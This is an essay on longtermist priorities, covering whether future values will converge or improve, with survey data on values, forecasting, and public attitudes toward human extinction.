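*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that our priorities should depend on how likely future people are to converge on the right values. It recommends concentrating on survival if they almost certainly will, trying to make our own values prevail if they almost certainly won't, and encouraging people to reflect if the odds are in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse resist the advice to seek power, partly because one person's efforts can achieve more in worlds where many people would converge. Someone who increased their share of power a hundredfold, from one billionth to one ten-millionth, would still control very little of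 the future.

A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* wondered why anyone should aim at a narrow target they will probably miss. The reader compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better ones. People could do this without knowing where the best future lies, but they would need to be able to recognise improvements.

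## Trends, past forecasts, surveys and experiments

Whether society is already heading towards a better future is partly an empirical question. We have no data on the far future, so we have to rely on evidence from the present and the recent past, and much depends on how far we can extrapolate from it.

### Extrapolating from present welfare

The simplest forecast assumes that the future will be like the present, but on a larger scale. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz project life as it is now onto other planets, the result depends on how many beings of each kind there would be, how much the welfare of each should count, and whether their lives would be worth living.

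For every person alive today, there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, about 10,000 vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these ratios to fall, though they note that meat consumption per person has risen for over fifty years.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average human life is probably good. Most people say in surveys that they are content, and people who record their feelings during the day report more positive emotions than negative ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also note that suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. That is weak evidence, because people can have many reasons to go on living besides their own welfare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves caution that someone may consider their life worth living even when it contains more bad than good, and that the suffering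 of the worst-off people may be intense enough to outweigh the happiness of the majority.

Wild animals are harder to assess. Most are small and belong to species that produce many young, most of which soon die painfully. How much this matters depends on how much a small animal's welfare counts, which could be judged by measures such as its brain size, mental abilities or number of neurons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled the total welfare of all beings in the future and found that it was positive if they weighted each being's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative if they used the square root of that number.

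A simplified example shows why this choice matters so much. Suppose a person has 10¹¹ neurons and a typical wild vertebrate has 10⁷. If welfare counts in proportion to neurons, it takes 10,000 of these animals to count as much as one person. If it counts in proportion to the square root, it takes only 100. Now suppose there are 10,000 animals per person, each person's welfare is +1, and each animal's welfare, before weighting, is −0.5. The total per person is

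1 − (10,000 × 0.5) / 10,000 = +0.5

with the first weighting, and

1 − (10,000 × 0.5) / 100 = −49

with the second. No survey of human happiness could make up a difference of that size. Insects could matter even more, because with billions of them per person even a minute weight might decide the result.

The example also shows that extrapolation requires some prediction of goals. If settlers took only 100 wild animals per person, the total would be +0.5 even with square roots. Whether they took 100 or 10,000 would depend partly on whether they wanted wilderness on their new planets and whether they minded what happened to the animals in it.

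Trends in human welfare are encouraging but uneven. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite falling violence and growing cooperation, and they expect people to spend more on mental health as they solve more basic problems. But reported happiness has barely risen recently, and mental health problems have become more common. The record is also short. Industrial society is about 200 years old, while the Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million years. The record also includes no digital minds, which might make up most of the future population.

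### Are values moving in one direction?

If welfare depends on what people want, we might do better to extrapolate values. The best-known data come from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise a trend that optimists might cite. As societies industrialise and then become knowledge economies, people tend to replace traditional values with secular ones, and to care less about survival and more about self-expression. Democracy is now so widely respected that most undemocratic governments claim to practise it, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

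Yet countries can follow a similar trend and still grow further apart. In 2024 researchers published an analysis of survey answers collected from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They measured how widely the national averages were spread on each of the 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds of the survey. The spread grew on 27 of them, including by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience.

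Values in some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. In other countries, values moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, widening the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.30.

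Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, so if wealth alone made people tolerant, we would expect the two to have changed by similar amounts. Across the whole sample, rich countries tended to have similar values. But neighbouring countries also grew more alike over the period, and countries with similar religions had similar values even after the researchers allowed for wealth and distance. Differences in values between countries grew mainly because rich Western countries moved away from everyone else.

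These data cover only forty years. On the questions where countries diverged most, the spread grew during the first five rounds and then levelled off, so a forecast that extended the early trend would already have been wrong. The survey also interviews different people each time, and it may miss some groups, such as indigenous populations. The choice of questions is a bigger problem for predicting S, because someone's opinion of divorce is weak evidence of whether their descendants would mind creating digital workers who suffer.

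Still, the divergence matters if values might lock in. If everyone's values were becoming more alike, it would matter less whose locked in, but these surveys suggest that they aren't, at least on tolerance and obedience.

### Reading history as moral progress

An optimist may care less about whether people agree than about whether their values are improving. Most societies have abolished slavery, given women more rights and stopped treating torture as public entertainment. If something about human beings produces changes like these, we might expect it to keep doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this only a weak argument that people will converge on the right values.

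We judge past values by our own, which are a product of the same history, so it is hardly surprising that history seems to have moved towards them. Suppose a society has firm views on ten yes-or-no moral questions and changes its mind about one of them, chosen at random, every century. By its present standards, it scores 10 out of 10 today, scored 9 a century ago and, on average, scored 8.2 a century before that. Its historians will see steady progress, although its values have changed at random. By the same standards, it will score 9 a century from now, so the apparent progress is no reason to expect more.

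This doesn't rule out every example of progress. Slaves objected to slavery at the time, so its abolition looks like progress even to people whose opinions did not come from modern values. Someone who wants to show that progress is real would do well to focus on cases like this, where the victims could judge the practice themselves.

Even real progress may have causes that won't last. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may owe their success to accidents. If Germany had won the Second World War, or if the industrial revolution had begun in China, people might now hold more authoritarian or less individualistic views and be equally satisfied with their progress. Liberal societies may also have prospered because liberal values suit an industrial or post-industrial economy. If so, the advantage could disappear once machines do nearly all the work. Or countries may have adopted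 similar values because this made trade easier and war less likely, which is another case of pressure to conform.

People can also easily overlook ways the world has become worse, especially since those who point them out may be defending unpopular opinions. Total utilitarians, for example, could regard smaller families as an enormous loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy. They also mention mass imprisonment and factory farming. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. They accept that people can dispute each example.

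The doubt most relevant to the far future is that past reforms came about partly because workers, women and oppressed minorities argued, marched and went on strike on their own behalf. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can't do this. Future people might design digital minds that never complain, even if their servitude is bad in some other way. And if it is good to create happy lives, people who never exist can't protest when others fail to create them.

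People sometimes reform without pressure from the victims. For example, as Danaher notes in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), people have become dramatically less tolerant of wanton cruelty to animals. But they also built factory farms during the same period. This fits Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that malice is rarer than indifference.

### Can anyone forecast values?

Extending a trend is only one way to predict what people will value. Danaher proposes studying the question systematically, which he calls axiological futurism (axiology is the theory of what is good and bad). This research can be predictive, about how values are likely to change, or normative, about how they should change. He observes that people who study the risks of new technology often expect enormous technical change but assume that values will stay much the same. They may therefore overlook futures that are good in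 unfamiliar ways, or fail to notice how easily good futures could be lost.

Danaher's method starts with a theory of the "axiological possibility space", the range of values that future civilisations could hold, including what they might consider good or bad and which beings they might think can benefit or suffer. Researchers then look for ways to explore that range and how a civilisation might move from one part of it to another. Danaher concentrates on what people consider good rather than on their rules of conduct, because he thinks the rules mostly follow from those values. For example, a society that doesn't believe animals can be harmed will have no rules that protect them for their own sake.

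One objection to forecasting values is that nobody can imagine a morality very different from their own. People do find this hard, and they often resist even novels that ask them to share an alien moral outlook. Danaher replies that historians and anthropologists regularly describe moral worlds they don't endorse. Buddhist communities, for instance, tend to give little value to the individual self or to righteous anger, while Western liberals value both. Another objection is that a forecast could make itself true or false, since people will promote the predicted values they like and resist the ones they dislike. Danaher accepts this but points out that it affects every forecast of human behaviour.

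He also accepts that precise predictions would probably be wrong. He aims to map the main possibilities so that people can plan for them. Such a map could reveal futures that nobody had thought of, which would help with the problem of unawareness, but it can't replace the probabilities in the basic formula. If the mapped futures are worth +100, 0 and −100, S could still lie anywhere between −100 and +100 until someone judges how likely each future is.

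In *Predicting what future people value*, Buhler rejects the idea that our descendants will either share our values or have values we can't predict, which is a tempting excuse for not trying to predict them. He thinks our descendants are unlikely to share our values, given how much values have changed throughout history. Expecting otherwise may be a case of the "end of history illusion", people's tendency to believe that they have changed a great deal in the past but won't change much from now on. He also thinks prediction is feasible, because researchers could study the causes of past changes, ask which values competition will favour, and consider what a long period of reflection might lead to.

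A reader asked what progress anyone had made, since nobody could yet have made a successful prediction. Buhler cited Bostrom's work on evolution and Robin Hanson's on races to settle space, both of which suggest that competition could remove compassionate values. He conceded that neither had made successful predictions or settled the debate, but thought they had identified important considerations. Later in the discussion he considered worlds very different from ours, where one kind of selection might occur but so might its exact opposite. He wrote that our opinion about which was more likely would then be "worth nothing", and that he had become more sympathetic to some version of the position he had criticised.

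We can check a few past predictions about how values would change. After the Cold War, some theorists of modernisation predicted that liberal values would spread around the world and that cultures would grow more alike. Surveys since 1981 are evidence against this on most of the 40 questions. The political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted instead that divisions would follow religion and language. He was somewhat more accurate, since religion has become a good predictor of which countries share values. But these were a few broad predictions about a few decades, so we can't tell how much of his success was luck.

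Predictions about other subjects might show whether long-range forecasting works in general. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an initial study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, mainly found that it is difficult to learn much from them, partly because forecasters were often too vague for anyone to judge whether they were right. Forecasts of values seem especially prone to this problem. If people's opinions became more compassionate but their treatment of farm animals did not, it would be unclear whether the forecast "People will become more compassionate" had come true.

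Researchers can also test a statistical method instead of a human forecaster. One researcher used the early results of randomised trials to predict their later results, over periods of up to 20 years, and compared the predictions with what happened. The errors grew fairly gradually, roughly in proportion to time, though there were too few data to rule out other patterns.

If errors really grew at that rate forever, even distant forecasts would keep a little value. Suppose we combine a forecast with whatever we expected beforehand, and that the two deserve equal weight for an event 20 years away. If the variance of the forecast's error grows in proportion to time, its weight after t years is

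1 / (1 + t/20).

This weight is one half at 20 years, about 2% at a thousand years and about 0.002% at a million. A forecast of +100 for a thousand years from now would raise an initial expectation of zero to about +2. If we had started with an expectation of −5, the result would be about −2.9, so the sign would depend on what we believed before making the forecast. The calculation also extends a 20-year pattern to a thousand years, and the trials measured the effects of particular programmes, not changes in what people wanted.

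*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* raises the worry that the difficulty of predicting our effects on the far future may cancel out the far future's enormous size. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss this problem in *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, they emphasise incomplete data and systems in which small causes can have large effects. Values may well spread in this way, since people copy each other and a single conqueror or prophet can change what millions believe.

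Forecasts of values may still be useful, but nobody can defend one by citing a good record of forecasting similarly far ahead, because no such record exists. The forecast that future people will dislike pain seems fairly secure because it rests on biology, but there is much less support for the forecast that they will care about the pain of beings unlike themselves.

### Does concern about extinction depend on a picture of the future?

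Most people who want humanity to survive have never tried to calculate S. Psychologists can test whether these people still rely on a forecast by changing what they believe about the future and seeing whether their judgements about extinction change.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment in which Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the opposite, because only the second war would destroy the whole future. Schubert and colleagues replaced nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. With 8 billion people alive, the step from no catastrophe to 80% adds 6.4 billion deaths and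 the step from 80% to 100% adds 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks the second step is worse must therefore care about something besides the number of deaths.

The researchers first asked participants to rank the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which of the two steps between outcomes was worse. Different groups saw different versions. One version had zebras instead of people, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the "utopia" version, survivors would recover and their descendants would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many chose the second step, to extinction.

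| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who prioritise existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American sample 855 and the student sample 196. The utopia version had a large effect in all three. The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, which could distort the comparison if different kinds of people were left out in each version. But the effect is far too large for these exclusions to explain. If we count everyone left out as not finding the second step worse, the figure still rises from 19% to 67% in the British sample, from 16% to 60% in the American sample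 and from 24% to 65% in the student sample.

The cause of the rise is less clear. In the British sample, about half of it came from simply reminding people that humanity could have a long future. Schubert and colleagues attribute the rest to the quality of that future, and they are probably partly right. But people given the utopia version were also told that humanity would recover, while those given the reminder were told only that it could. The utopia version also included the claim that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which might matter to someone who cares more about achievement than happiness. A cleaner experiment would keep the recovery and the length of the future the same and vary only its quality.

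No participants saw a version in which the future would be terrible, so we don't know whether describing a miserable future would make extinction seem acceptable, only that describing a wonderful one made it seem worse. Someone who values humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, might give the same answer as a total utilitarian about a utopia and disagree only about a dystopia.

In an earlier survey in the same paper, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans about extinction, and 78% called it bad. On average, respondents expected the future to be about as good as the present, rating it 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction. The correlation was 0.51, so differences in expectations statistically account for about a quarter of the variation in how bad respondents considered extinction.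 This doesn't show that higher expectations made extinction seem worse, since people who are fond of humanity may both expect more from it and mind more about losing it. Still, the average respondent strongly wanted to prevent extinction without expecting the future to be much better than the present.

The people in the last column of the table already give priority to reducing existential risk. The researchers recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and related groups on social media, and only 71 remained in the final sample. Among those who saw the version with no further information and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 of 28 thought the second step was worse. They may have assumed a good future without being told to, or they may think extinction is uniquely bad whatever the future would be like. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the difference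 matters to anyone who wants to know whether their work depends on a forecast.

The American and Oxford samples were attempts to repeat the British result, and the paper reports five further supporting studies. Later work confirms the simpler finding that most people think extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143. In each sample, 66% to 70% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, and 6% to 9% said it would be good. This is not an independent check of the utopia version's effect, because the later surveys did not repeat that version and Caviola worked on both papers.

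Coleman and colleagues asked Americans why extinction would be bad. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who would die. Caring about that pain requires no forecast of the far future. The loss of progress concerns what people have already achieved, although it may also include what they would have gone on to do. Only the duty clearly concerns future people, and someone can feel a duty to protect them without an opinion about how happy they will be.

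People's priorities seem even less dependent on calculation. The median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to be 30% before prevention deserved to be society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them about a risk to a city of a million. This lowered the chance of extinction that people required from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't significantly change how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and causes such as health and education. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value didn't change participants' priorities either.

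This could mean that people's priorities are fairly fixed and that they use probabilities and values mainly to explain those priorities afterwards. But Coleman and colleagues also allow that the trained participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or that people were already weighing probabilities roughly as the training taught. Answers also depend heavily on the question. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When the second sample ranked eight causes, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

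### A vote on survival or better futures

People who have thought about these arguments for years might give more stable answers. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible, held a debate week on this question. It asked readers to mark on a scale how much they agreed or disagreed that, at the margin, reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better than increasing the value of futures in which we survive. A footnote explained "at the margin" as meaning where the next talented person or donor without a preference of their own would do the most good.

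The voters chose to take part, and most readers of that website already accept that distant generations matter, so we can't infer from their votes what the public or philosophers in general believe. Comments in the debate's *Discussion Thread* also show that people who chose the same position on the scale could mean very different things by it.

Some disagreed with the claim because they expected the future to be bad on balance, or not reliably good. Others thought that the best futures were much better than the likely ones and that few people were working to reach them. One voter agreed with the claim mainly because they doubted that anyone knew how to improve the future, and another thought improvement was probably more important but much harder. These people could all have agreed about S. A pessimist could vote for survival because they thought improvement was hopeless, while an optimist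 could vote for better futures because they thought humanity was safe.

Voters also disagreed about what would count as extinction. The footnotes defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction if the AI survived. One voter ignored this definition because it was so far from the ordinary meaning. An organiser suggested counting such a takeover as extinction if the AI was not conscious or had no moral value. Another participant objected that people who disagreed about morality would then disagree about whether extinction had happened. This difficulty affected the answers to a question meant to measure something else. Beckstead's broad use of "humanity" raises the same difficulty with the word "survival".

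One voter gave a reason for preferring survival that seems to avoid forecasting. Visions of the future that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to this voter now, so they were reluctant to impose their vision on later generations and wanted only to make sure there would be some. Another participant replied that this reasoning was self-defeating, because we have less reason to want a future if its values are likely to look bad to us. The reply goes too far, since people can expect to disagree with their descendants and still trust them to correct some of today's mistakes. But that trust is also a forecast, and the voter's example gives it some support only if we think a century of changing values has been an improvement on the whole.
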